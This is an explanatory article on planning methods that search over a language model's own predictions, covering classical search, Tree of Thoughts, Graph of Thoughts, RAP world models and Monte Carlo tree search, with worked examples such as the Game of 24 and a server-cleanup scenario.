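# Tree and graph search over a language model's own predictions of consequences

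## What it means to search over a model's own predictions

Tree and graph search over a language model's own predictions is a planning method for AI systems. An ordinary program prompts a language model to list the possible actions in a situation and predict what each would lead to. The program scores the answers, then repeats the process from the most promising predicted situations. This builds a branching record of possible futures, all in text, from which the program picks a course of action. The search techniques come from an older branch of computer science, in which programs search for routes, chess moves or delivery schedules. A route-finding program uses a map to determine where each road leads, while this method uses the language model's predictions to determine where each action leads.

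### Language models and agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Reasoning, agents, and related LLM-using tools*, a set of 2026 course notes from the University of Illinois, describes the output as roughly what an average writer on the better parts of the internet would write next. That description fits a newly pretrained model better than a modern assistant, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, but both have the same interface.

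A language model continues its input text, the prompt, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability $p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$ for every token $y_t$ it could add, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:t-1}$ are the tokens generated so far. A separate rule then picks one. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes the common rules, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable.

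The same prompt can yield different text because of the random draw. Suppose a prompt ends "The road to Dunmore stops at a", and the model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "bridge" 0.3. Two runs may differ at the next word. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one run will probably go on to describe a dead end and the other a crossing. Both will read equally well, so a reader can't tell from the wording which one matches the actual road. An engineer can't tell by inspecting the model either, because a language model is for most purposes a black box, and nobody can read off the reasons for its outputs.

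Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps before the answer. It improves results on arithmetic, logic and similar problems because each step becomes part of the text the next one depends on. Sharon calls the chain linear and non-backtracking, meaning that the model commits to one line of reasoning and carries an early error through to the end. This describes the original technique well, but it fits reasoning models less well, since they are trained to produce a long chain before answering and often go back and correct themselves partway. Even so, everything such a model considers is in one stream of text, and no outside program keeps a list of the alternatives or decides which to explore next.

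A single call to a language model only produces text. To make the model act, a programmer runs it in a loop. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a system a "language agent" if it repeatedly calls a language model to pursue goals stated in natural language. On each turn, the program sends the model the goal and a record of events so far, and the model generates an action, such as a web search or a command. The program carries out the action and adds the resulting observation to the next prompt.

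AutoGPT, an early system of this kind, added some structure. Seth Herd described it in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. A user enters a top-level goal, and the program uses a scripted prompt to have the model break it into subgoals. Each subgoal leads to an action, after which the program calls the model again to judge whether the subgoal has succeeded. If it has, the program moves on; otherwise, it tries again. Herd noted that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or sidetracked.

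He also wanted such systems to stop and think before acting. His example is a person who wants to cross a rickety bridge but has a bad feeling about it, and who may stand there for a while working out what is likely to happen. Herd argued that language models alone cannot do this because they get one forward pass (one run of the network's computation) to make the decision. This overstates the limit, since a model runs a new pass for every token and can write out a prediction before it answers. But his concern does apply to a plain agent loop, where nothing requires the model to predict what an action will do before the program carries it out.

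Herd's remedy included a small tree search over predicted outcomes, and he sketched a rule for running it. The rule scores an option as its expected reward, minus the estimated risk, plus a figure for time pressure. If the score is below 5, the system has the model project the outcome again and revise the estimates; if the option still looks poor, the system turns to another one. Once time pressure passes 10, it goes back to the parent goal and looks for a plan that avoids the decision. Herd admitted that the rule looks arbitrary. It matters more to a builder that the rewards and risks would be estimates taken from the model's own text.

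### Classical search

A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare treats search as the extreme case of what one can do with a trained model at the time of use. Search leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and uses the model to look through a space of possibilities for the best answer. The lecture connects this with much older methods such as tree search and breadth-first search, which are easiest to understand without a language model involved.

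Suppose a driver wants to get from Alton to Garth. Three roads leave Alton, running 5 km to Barrow, 2 km to Colby and 5 km to Dunmore. A 7 km road connects Barrow to Garth. Another road runs 3 km from Colby to Elton, and from there it is 3 km to Garth. Dunmore is close to Garth but across a river from it, and its only road leads back to Alton.

The problem has three parts. The start state is being in Alton. The successor function takes a town and returns the towns one road away. The goal test takes a town and returns "true" for Garth and "false" for everywhere else. Sharon writes the three as $(s_0, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{G})$. Search is classical when all three are fixed before it begins. The program builds a tree from the start state, and each node records a town, the node it came from and the distance driven so far.

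Search algorithms differ mainly in which node they open next. Breadth-first search looks at every town one road from Alton before any town two roads away, so it finds the route with the fewest roads. That route goes through Barrow and is 12 km long, while the route through Colby and Elton is 8 km. Depth-first search follows one route as far as it goes and backs up only when it is stuck, so it may well go to Dunmore first.

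Neither of these uses the fact that some towns look closer to Garth than others. A heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal, and for roads the usual choice is the straight-line distance. Suppose this is 6 km from Barrow, 5 from Colby, 4 from Dunmore and 3 from Elton. Beam search proceeds level by level, keeping only a fixed number of the best-scoring candidates at each. With a beam of two it keeps Dunmore and Colby and reaches Garth through Colby, but with a beam of one it keeps only Dunmore and never reaches Garth.

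An algorithm called A* does better on this map. It adds the distance already driven, $g$, to the heuristic, $h$, and always opens the node with the lowest total, $f = g + h$. Colby scores 2 + 5 = 7, Dunmore 9 and Barrow 11. A* therefore opens Colby, finds Elton at 5 + 3 = 8, and reaches Garth after 8 km without opening Dunmore. Because the straight-line distance never overestimates the distance by road, A* is certain to find the shortest route.

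A map also illustrates the difference between a tree and a graph. If another road joined Barrow to Colby, a driver could reach Colby in two ways. A tree search would store these as two nodes and explore onward from both, whereas a graph search would store Colby as one node and keep the shorter route to it.

All of these algorithms can waste time, and beam search can miss the goal entirely. But none of them can plan a route over a bridge that doesn't exist, because only the heuristic is a guess, not the successor function.

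### A loose search

A short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI risk, describes what happens when the successor function is also a guess. The opening post, "LLM+Planners hybridisation for friendly AGI" by the user installgentoo, cites an April 2023 paper as evidence, so the exchange dates from 2023 or later. Installgentoo complains that every large language model is a black box and that attempts to align one by tuning it keep failing. The user instead proposes having the model translate its surroundings into STRIPS, a formal planning language that lists each action's required conditions and effects. A classical planner would then find a plan, and a final step would translate the plan into ordinary language or commands.

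The post acknowledges that STRIPS is primitive, that richer languages would need new planners built almost from scratch, and that a naive version would face a combinatorial explosion, with too many possible plans for any computer to search. Giving the language model a larger role in planning might help with these problems, but it would also reintroduce a black box, though perhaps one made up of several smaller models that are easier to interpret.

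Herd replied that he also expected people to add planning to language models. He expected this planning to be "a loose search algorithm", as he thinks it is in humans, over the statements a model makes about possible future states and the outcomes of actions. He thought it would be closer to a tree of thought or graph of thought than to any existing search algorithm, "because the state space isn't well defined independently of the algorithm". He accepted that this makes the planner more dependent on the black box, and hoped to make it safe through rules in plain language and review of the plans. installgentoo then asked whether he wanted to build a demonstration with GPT-4 and Fast Downward, a classical planner.

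Herd's remark about the state space matters most here. On the map, the roads out of Colby stay the same no matter who checks them or how often. In a loose search, the program gives the model an action ("take the road to Dunmore") and a state statement, which is a piece of text describing a situation ("The driver is in Alton with half a tank of fuel"). The model's reply becomes the next state. If one call produces a Dunmore with a bridge and another produces a Dunmore without one, the search contains both versions, and there is no map to check them against. The states available to search therefore depend on what the model happens to generate during the search.

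The two proposals fit on a range of planning methods described in Sharon's paper. At one end, a model writes a whole plan in one go, which Sharon considers unreliable even in simple domains. At the other end, the model only translates the problem for a classical planner, which does the rest, as installgentoo suggested. This works well when the problem has a clean formal description, but gives up much of the model's flexibility when it doesn't. Tree-of-thought methods are in between. A program called the search controller stores the tree and chooses which node to expand and when to stop. It calls the model only for local jobs such as suggesting a next step or judging a partial result. Herd's loose search is also in between, but there the model also predicts consequences.

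### Three kinds of tree search

People use "tree search with a language model" for at least three procedures, and they fail in different ways.

One kind of search is over partial solutions. Each node holds the problem and the reasoning so far, and each branch adds a thought, which is a piece of generated text that the search treats as a single step. In a mathematics problem, a thought might be a line of working. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes the move from one state to the next in such tasks as concatenation, meaning that the new thought is added to the end of the old text. The resulting state is certain even when the thought is mistaken, and going back only requires dropping some text.

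The main subject here is search over predicted consequences, which is what Herd had in mind. Each node holds a state statement, and each branch is an action together with the model's account of what would follow. In separate calls, a proposer suggests actions, a predictor states what situation each would lead to, and an evaluator scores that situation. Often the same model fills all three roles under different prompts. Li calls these roles the policy, transition model and value function, terms from the theory of sequential decisions, and counts eight designs that use a language model as the policy, two as the transition model and fourteen as the value function. Because Li counted designs rather than papers, the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that researchers have tried a much wider variety of designs for proposing and scoring than for predicting.

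These two kinds overlap. If the thoughts are themselves actions, such as "put block A on block B", then a list of them implies an arrangement of blocks even though no node describes it. Sharon therefore argues that a sequence of thoughts holds the same information as a state of the world. This is true when each action has exactly one possible result. But when a web page may fail to load, or another person may say yes or no, the same list of actions can lead to several situations. A planner that never writes down which one it expects still relies on a prediction, but nobody can check it.

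The remaining kind is search over states that the agent actually reaches by acting. The world or a simulator supplies the next state, and the model only chooses the action. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) give a model this access to planning problems in PDDL, a standard formal language for them. The model picks one action at a time, sees the resulting state, and can reset the simulator and try again. Outside a simulator, there may be no reset. In Li's comparison of tasks, steps of pure reasoning are always reversible, actions on websites or in a household are only sometimes reversible, and turns in a goal-directed conversation are irreversible.

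For the driver in Alton, the first procedure extends a written itinerary, the predictive search has the model predict what Dunmore is like, and search by acting means driving there to look, a trip of 5 km each way. A single agent can combine them, for example by predicting the results of several actions, taking the best one and planning again from what it observes. Anyone evaluating such an agent needs to know which procedure produced its results. A high success rate in a simulator is no evidence that the model can predict consequences, because the simulator supplied them all.

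## Branching, scoring and combining thoughts

Most of the know-how for building these planners comes from search over partial solutions. The best-known version is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It builds on the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who in the 1950s began to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Programmers wrote the search heuristic by hand for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the Go program AlphaGo learned its own from data. *Tree of Thoughts* instead prompts a language model to reason about each partial solution in words and then score it.

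Anyone implementing the method has to decide how large each thought is, how the proposer generates candidates, how the evaluator scores them, and in what order the search controller explores them.

### The four choices

A thought should be small enough that the model can produce several plausible and different ones, but big enough that the evaluator can tell whether it helps. A whole book is too big because the model would struggle to keep even one coherent, and a single token is too small to evaluate. Yao and colleagues used a line of arithmetic for a number puzzle, a word for a crossword and a short plan for a piece of writing. Larger thoughts make the tree shallower and reduce the computation needed for the search, but a mistake in the middle of one does more harm because the controller can only keep or drop the whole thought. Sharon mentions a design in which thoughts in the same tree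 can range from one step to the entire rest of the solution, so the number of thoughts on a branch is a poor measure of how close it is to an answer.

The proposer can sample candidates independently or list them in a single reply. In independent sampling, the controller sends the same prompt several times and relies on randomness for variety. This suits thoughts that can vary a lot, such as paragraphs, because two samples will rarely be the same. When a thought is only a word or a line, independent samples keep repeating the most likely one, so Yao and colleagues asked for a list instead. The earlier candidates are in the model's context, which helps it avoid exact repeats, and generating eight candidates takes one call instead of eight. Sharon warns that models trained to follow instructions tend to settle on a few likely approaches, so the candidates in a list may vary less in meaning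 than independent samples would.

The evaluator can score each state separately or compare several states and vote. For separate scores, the model outputs a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", which the controller converts to a number (2, 1 and 0 in Sharon's example). The model can base its score on trying a few steps ahead or on common sense, such as that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. For a vote, the prompt lists all the candidates and the model picks the most promising. Voting is easier when quality is hard to express as a number, as with the coherence of a passage. But a vote only compares the candidates in the prompt, so the winner may still be a bad plan, and as Sharon notes, the result can't rank it against states from another part of the tree. A search therefore needs separate scores if it compares distant branches or abandons branches below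 a fixed score. With either method, the controller can repeat the prompt and combine the replies to reduce the effect of random sampling.

The last choice is the order of the search. Yao and colleagues' breadth-first version is, despite its name, the beam search that missed Garth with a beam of one. From the set $S'_t$ of new candidates at each level, it keeps the $b$ best:

$$S_t = \arg\max_{S \subset S'_t,\ |S| = b} \ \sum_{s \in S} V(s)$$

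Here $V(s)$ is the evaluator's score for state $s$. This order lets the controller compare alternatives, and a builder can calculate in advance how much computation the search will need. But once a state drops out of the best $b$, the search can't return to it. The depth-first version explores the most promising candidate first and backs up when a score falls to a threshold. It reaches a complete answer sooner and can recover from a bad choice, but it has no built-in limit on how long it searches, so it needs a cap on the number of steps.

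The systems Sharon surveyed mostly used beam search for short solutions and methods that follow one path to its end for longer ones. Following one path also makes more efficient use of hardware, because a model can reuse its stored computations when it extends the text it has just processed. Newer serving software reuses them for any branches that share an opening, which should reduce this advantage.

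### One game, call by call

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. One of Yao and colleagues' examples uses 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is one operation and the numbers left after it, so every game takes three thoughts.

At the first level there are six pairs of numbers to choose from. Each pair has one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients, which makes 36 possible moves. Suppose the proposer lists eight of them, including these:

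- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13
- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13
- 10 × 13 = 130, leaving 4, 9 and 130

The evaluator might label the first one "sure" because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. It might correctly label the last one "impossible" because 130 is too big. The third is harder to judge. No combination of 10, 13 and 13 makes 24, but the numbers are about the right size, so a quick evaluation may well give "maybe". The beam has five places, so it can keep a few dead ends like this without dropping the good move.

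At the second level, the controller sends 4, 4 and 10 back to the proposer, which might return 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. At the third level, 4 × 6 = 24, and the three lines together give (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The branch that began with 10 − 4 = 6 can also reach 4 and 6, through 13 − 9 = 4. As with the two ways to reach Colby, a plain tree search would then explore the same state twice.

Even this small puzzle takes many calls. Yao and colleagues kept five states per level and scored each candidate three times. They did not fix the length of the proposer's list, though *Framework of Thoughts* confirms that it had more than three entries. The table below assumes a list of eight.

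| Level | States expanded | Proposal calls | Candidates | Scoring calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 88 | 264 |

A search with $T$ levels, a beam of $b$, $k$ proposals per call and $n$ scoring samples makes $1 + b(T-1)$ proposal calls and $nk$ times as many scoring calls. Here that comes to 11 and 264, so 96% of the calls are for scoring. Many of these are unnecessary, because only one number remains at the third level and a line of code can test whether it is 24. That test would save 120 calls, so a builder who wants fewer calls should add it before shortening the list of proposals.

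### The 2023 experiments

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023 with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. For the Game of 24, they took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by how long people take to solve them, and tested on games 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
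| Direct answer, with up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state per level | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states per level | 74% |

It is fairer to compare the tree search's 74% with the 49% for the best of 100 chains than with the 4% people usually quote. An ordinary program can check whether an expression equals 24, so anyone who draws 100 chains can keep one that works. The gain of 25 points is still large, and the reason is fairly clear. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first step, often within the first three words, such as "4 + 9". A chain that opens this way cannot reach 24, however it continues, but the tree search can continue from other first steps.

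On the same assumptions as before, a beam width of one state per level takes 75 calls and a width of five takes 275, so the rise from 45% to 74% requires nearly four times as many calls.

Yao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 for proposing thoughts, scoring them, or both. The search solved 64% of games with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 scoring, 31% with the roles reversed, and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both roles. Good proposals matter more than good scores in this game, so a builder could save money by using a cheaper evaluator. This may not carry over to tasks where a bad state is harder to recognise.

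The cost figures are less reliable. Yao and colleagues report that the tree search used 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens per game and cost $0.74, while 100 chains used 6,700 and 2,200 and cost $0.47. The search cost more despite using fewer tokens of both kinds, so at least one figure is probably wrong, most likely the prompt count. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) supports this suspicion, because its leaner search solved 81% of games with 15,300 tokens and Tree of Thoughts used even more in the same comparison. Yao and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a search may generate 5 to 100 times as many tokens as one chain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the extra running cost at about 100 times. They also tried to estimate how much extra training would give the same improvement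 as each such technique, but they had too little data to do this for Tree of Thoughts.

In the second task, creative writing, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It used a small search, writing five plans and voting five times for the best, then writing five passages from that plan and voting again. Over 100 sets of sentences, GPT-4 gave the tree search passages an average of 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct writing. Some of the authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred tree search in 41 cases and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 about equal.

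This is weaker evidence than the number puzzle provides. GPT-4 both chose the passages and graded them, so a bias in its votes could also have raised the final scores. The human judges were few and had a stake in the result. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised a directly written passage, the average score rose from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above that of the tree search. Revising the tree search's passages raised their average to 7.91.

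The search went deeper on crosswords, which were 5×5 grids with ten clues each. The test set had only 20 puzzles. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, limited to 100 steps. At each state, the controller identified the letters fixed by the filled-in words, then prompted the proposer five times for the next word and a confidence level. The evaluator assessed whether any word could still fit each remaining clue. If it rated any clue impossible, the controller backtracked.

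| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Same, choosing the best state visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
| Same, without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Same, without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

The search solved 4 of the 20 games. It reached the correct answer in 3 others but didn't output it, because it always returned the deepest state it had explored. Pruning could also reject a correct grid as impossible, because small crosswords rely on rare words and GPT-4 took some of these for mistakes. For example, it treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the correct answer in 4 games, including 3 that the pruned search had missed, but it output only one of these answers.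 It did worse overall because it wasted its 100 steps on hopeless branches. Pruning can therefore help even when the evaluator is often wrong, although it will permanently rule out some correct answers.

The version without backtracking could take only 20 steps, and this limit may explain part of its drop to 20% of words correct. With 20 puzzles, each one solved adds 5 percentage points to the last column.

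The search added little on easier tasks. Yao and colleagues tried a simple version on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it scored 90%, compared with 86% for chain of thought. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which mostly depend on knowing facts, it scored 83%, compared with 82%. The researchers recommend the method only where chain of thought performs poorly.

### The same puzzles since then

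Later results for Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 vary widely. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a run in which the method solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen games with GPT-4. *MDToC* (2025) reports 74% with GPT-4 Turbo and 88% with the later GPT-4o, compared with 9% for chain of thought with GPT-4o. The choice of games and the wording of the prompts may explain much of the spread, which is a reason not to treat 74% as a fixed property of the method.

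The game is also easy for classical search. A program can try all 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 possible sequences of moves in a fraction of a second. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) found that a search could discard an average of 88.2% of the states because they contained nothing new. The 2023 models had trouble because they wrote out one attempt from left to right, which is a poor way to do trial and error.

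Developers have since trained models to do more of the trial and error themselves. *TSLM* (2026) describes a model trained on complete search trees written out as text. It solved 100% of its test games, while the comparison method solved 17%. Reasoning models also do far better than GPT-4 did with a single chain. In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of games, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. On the harder half, they solved 65%, 22% and 32%.

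The models seem to fail at search rather than arithmetic. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder set. It calculated correctly but often concluded that a solvable game had no solution. Some other models looped through long chains of reasoning until they crashed or gave up. A search controller guards against both faults by recording which moves remain untried.

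All of these reasoning models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. A model that can write and run code doesn't need to search in prose, since a dozen lines of Python can solve every Game of 24 puzzle. The game still clearly illustrates how branching and scoring work, but it is no longer a good reason to build a tree search.

### Combining thoughts in a graph

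In a tree, every thought has one parent. If one branch gets the first half of a problem right and another gets the second half right, the controller has to choose between them. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023), in *Graph of Thoughts*, removed this restriction. Their program stores thoughts as the vertices of a directed graph, and an edge from one thought to another means that the model used the first to write the second. Three operations change the graph:

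- Generating takes one thought and produces several new ones, as in a tree.
- Refining sends a thought back to the model for improvement, which appears in the graph as a loop from the thought to itself.
- Aggregating takes several thoughts and produces one that combines them, so the new thought has several parents.

A scoring function and a ranking function then determine which thoughts to keep. In the published design, the user writes the sequence of operations before the run starts, for instance "split into four, sort each part, keep the best attempts, merge in pairs". The model fills in the content but doesn't choose where to branch or what to merge. As tested, Graph of Thoughts is therefore closer to a fixed procedure with quality checks than to an open-ended search.

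Besta and colleagues measure the benefit of merging by the "volume" of a thought, the number of earlier thoughts with a path to it. A tree that splits in two at every thought, for three levels below the start, contains 15 thoughts, but only three of them feed into any one final thought. Merging the eight final thoughts in pairs until one remains adds seven thoughts, and all 21 others can feed into the last one, which is only six steps from the start. A single chain of 22 thoughts would give its last thought the same volume but would take 21 steps, and the model couldn't write the thoughts in parallel because each depends on the one before.

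For $N$ thoughts with branching factor $k$, the general pattern is:

| Arrangement | Steps to the final thought | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | $N$ | $N$ |
| $k$ separate chains | $N/k$ | $N/k$ |
| Tree | $\log_k N$ | $O(\log_k N)$ |
| Tree merged back to one thought | $\log_k N$ | $N$ |

Volume counts the thoughts that could have influenced a result, whether or not they improved it. A mistake in any of those 21 thoughts could also affect the answer.

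The main experiment was sorting lists of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. GPT-3.5 did this badly on long lists, mostly because it lost or added copies of a digit. Besta and colleagues had it sort short pieces of the list and merge them, much as the classic merge sort algorithm does. An ordinary program scored each attempt by counting errors. For an input $a$ and an output $b$ of length $m$, the score is $X + Y$, where

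$$X = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \mathrm{sgn}\big(\max(b_i - b_{i+1},\, 0)\big), \qquad Y = \sum_{d=0}^{9} \big|\,\#_d(b) - \#_d(a)\,\big|$$

$X$ is the number of neighbouring pairs of digits in the wrong order, and $Y$ is the number of missing or extra digits. The symbol $\#_d$ is the number of times the digit $d$ appears. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the model returns 0, 3, 1, the output has one pair out of order and is missing one 3, so its score is 2.

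Besta and colleagues sorted 100 lists with each method to compare Graph of Thoughts with two versions of Tree of Thoughts, one wide and shallow and the other narrower and deeper. On lists of 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than the wide tree and cost over 31% less. The paper's headline claim that the method raises sorting quality by 62% refers to this reduction in error, but is easy to misread as a general gain in accuracy. Compared with the deeper tree, the reduction was about 69% at 128 digits and 61% at 64, but negligible at 32. On lists of 64 digits, Graph of Thoughts also had about 65% less error than chain of thought and 83% less than a direct answer, though both cost far less to run.

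It makes sense that the gain from splitting grew with list length. GPT-3.5 could sort a short list in one call, so splitting didn't help there. It couldn't sort a long list that way, but it could sort the pieces, and merging two sorted lists is easier than sorting one long list from scratch. Besta and colleagues recommend splitting a task until the model can usually do each piece with a single prompt. Splitting further is inefficient because every call repeats the same instructions and worked examples, which outweigh the content when the pieces are small. The team limited this overhead by shortening the examples along with the pieces.

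Merging works here because the model can sort each half independently. The pieces are also independent in the paper's other tasks, such as finding the common elements of two sets or counting the countries named in a text. In the Game of 24, partial results are only sometimes independent. The partial results 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6 use different numbers, so a program could merge them into 4 × 6 = 24. But 13 − 9 = 4 and 13 − 10 = 3 both use the 13, so they can't be parts of the same answer. Merging therefore helps less in this game. In *MDToC*'s tests, Graph of Thoughts beat Tree of Thoughts by 90% to 88% with GPT-4o and by 81% to 74% with GPT-4 Turbo.

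### Thoughts that a program can check

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks where something other than the model can check whether a thought is right. Arithmetic can check the Game of 24, a dictionary can rule out non-words in a crossword, and a short program can count sorting errors. The exceptions are creative writing and merging legal documents, one of Besta and colleagues' tasks, where the model itself rated the results, though a person can also read the text and judge it.

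After 13 − 9 = 4, the numbers left are 4, 4 and 10, and if the model writes something else, a program can catch the error immediately. A program can't check a forecast this way. The model may have imagined the bridge at Dunmore, and five votes may well favour that route because it promises a short trip. Merging doesn't help either, since the driver can take only one road out of Alton, and forecasts for Barrow and Dunmore can't be joined the way two sorted halves can. The 2023 results show that a model can search well when each step leads where the text says it does, but they don't show how well it can predict where a step leads.

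## Predicting what each action leads to and planning on the predictions

Unlike a move in the Game of 24, an instruction such as "delete the old log files" doesn't show what situation will result, so the predictor has to describe that situation before the planner can score it or plan further.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on a server that several teams share. The start state is a piece of text:

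> The data disk holds 1,000 GB and has 40 GB free. Old logs take up 120 GB, project archives 300 GB and backups 250 GB. A second disk has 400 GB free. The goal is to have at least 200 GB free on the data disk without any team losing work.

A search over partial solutions would score a plan such as "delete the logs, then compress the archives" by how sensible it looks. A predictive search first calls the predictor once for each action, and the replies might be:

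| Action | Predicted state |
|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 160 GB free. The old logs are gone and all services are running. |
| Compress the archives | About 220 GB free. The archives take up 120 GB and open more slowly. |
| Move the backups to the second disk | 290 GB free, and 150 GB free on the second disk. The nightly backup job still writes to the old folder. |

The evaluator can now compare each state with the goal. Deleting the logs leaves the disk 40 GB short, so that branch needs another action. Moving the backups meets the target, but a backup job then needs a new setting, which the evaluator could not have learned from the wording of the action.

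A prediction can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. On Linux, deleting a file doesn't free its space while a running program still has the file open. If a service has one of the big logs open, the real disk may be almost as full as before, even though the search continues from the predicted 160 GB.

Researchers call a predictor of this kind a world model, a term from older work on robots and game-playing programs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, define a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state in text:

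$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks the new state as a prediction. The definition covers a prompted language model, a model trained to make such predictions, and an ordinary program.

A builder has to decide whether the predictor rewrites the whole state or describes only the change. Li and colleagues find that whole states suit compact settings such as text games. Descriptions of changes suit web pages, since a page can run to thousands of tokens and a click may alter only a few items. A description of the change is often enough to score an action, but planning further ahead requires a full state to start from. For example, "This frees 120 GB" provides most of the information needed to score an action, but predicting the result of the next action also requires the location of the backups.

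### One model in three roles

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, developed a method called Reasoning via Planning, or RAP. A single language model proposes the actions, predicts the states and supplies most of the scores. Its weights stay the same throughout, and only the prompt changes:

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid s_t, c), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(s \mid s_t, a_t, c')$$

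Here $c$ is a prompt with worked examples of choosing an action, and $c'$ is a prompt with worked examples of predicting a result. The output is a path of alternating states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$. A chain of thought for the same task would usually contain only the actions, so the model would have to track the situation without writing it down.

The clearest case is Blocksworld, a standard planning test in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into stacks. The predictor's prompt starts with the rules, including that the hand can hold only one block and can't pick up a block with another on top. It then gives worked examples, the current state and an action. If the action is to pick up the brown block, the model writes only what changes, which is that the hand now holds the block and the block is no longer on the table. RAP then produces a full description of the new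 state by adding the conditions that have become true to the old one and removing those that no longer hold.

Hao and colleagues also applied RAP to school mathematics and logic puzzles. In mathematics, a state is the set of values worked out so far, an action is the next sub-question, and the predictor answers it. In logic, a state is a fact, and an action is choosing a rule to apply to it. Both tasks consist of reasoning steps with no world outside the text, so only Blocksworld tests the kind of forecasting the server needs.

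RAP can draw its scores, which it calls rewards, from four sources:

- **Likelihood of the action.** This is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action. If the model gives "delete the old logs" 0.5 and "move the backups" 0.2, the rewards are −0.69 and −1.61. They reflect how natural each action seems to the model before it has predicted any result.
- **Agreement among predictions.** The controller samples the prediction several times and uses the share of the most common answer. If seven of ten samples give 160 GB free, the reward is 0.7. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a high reward.
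- **Self-evaluation.** The prompt asks whether the step is correct, and the reward is the probability that the next word is "Yes".
- **A task heuristic.** A program compares the predicted state with the goal. For Blocksworld it counts how many of the goal's conditions hold and adds a very large bonus when they all do.

The heuristic depends on the model's predictions, even though it looks like the most objective of the four because ordinary code can calculate it. The code works on the predicted state, so a program that checks for 200 GB of free space will approve a plan that the model wrongly predicts will reach 200 GB.

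Different tasks call for different combinations of rewards. Hao and colleagues used likelihood and the heuristic for Blocksworld. For mathematics, they combined self-evaluation $r_1$ and agreement $r_2$ as $r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$, so a very low value of either lowers the whole reward.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search can't return to a state it has dropped, which is risky with predictions because an action can look good at first and turn out badly three steps later. RAP instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm behind AlphaGo. It restarts from the initial state many times, mostly exploring the branches that have done well so far but occasionally trying the others.

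For each action it has tried, the controller stores a visit count and a value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates future reward. Each iteration has four phases.

**Selection.** The controller starts at the root and moves down the tree until it reaches a node with no children. At each node it takes the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current state and $N(c(s,a))$ is the number of visits to the child that the action leads to. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the weight $w$ sets its size. Suppose the server agent has made eight visits in all, and $w = 1$:

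| Action | $Q$ | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 0.6 | 3 | 0.83 | 1.43 |
| Compress the archives | 0.5 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Move the backups | 0.7 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.42 |

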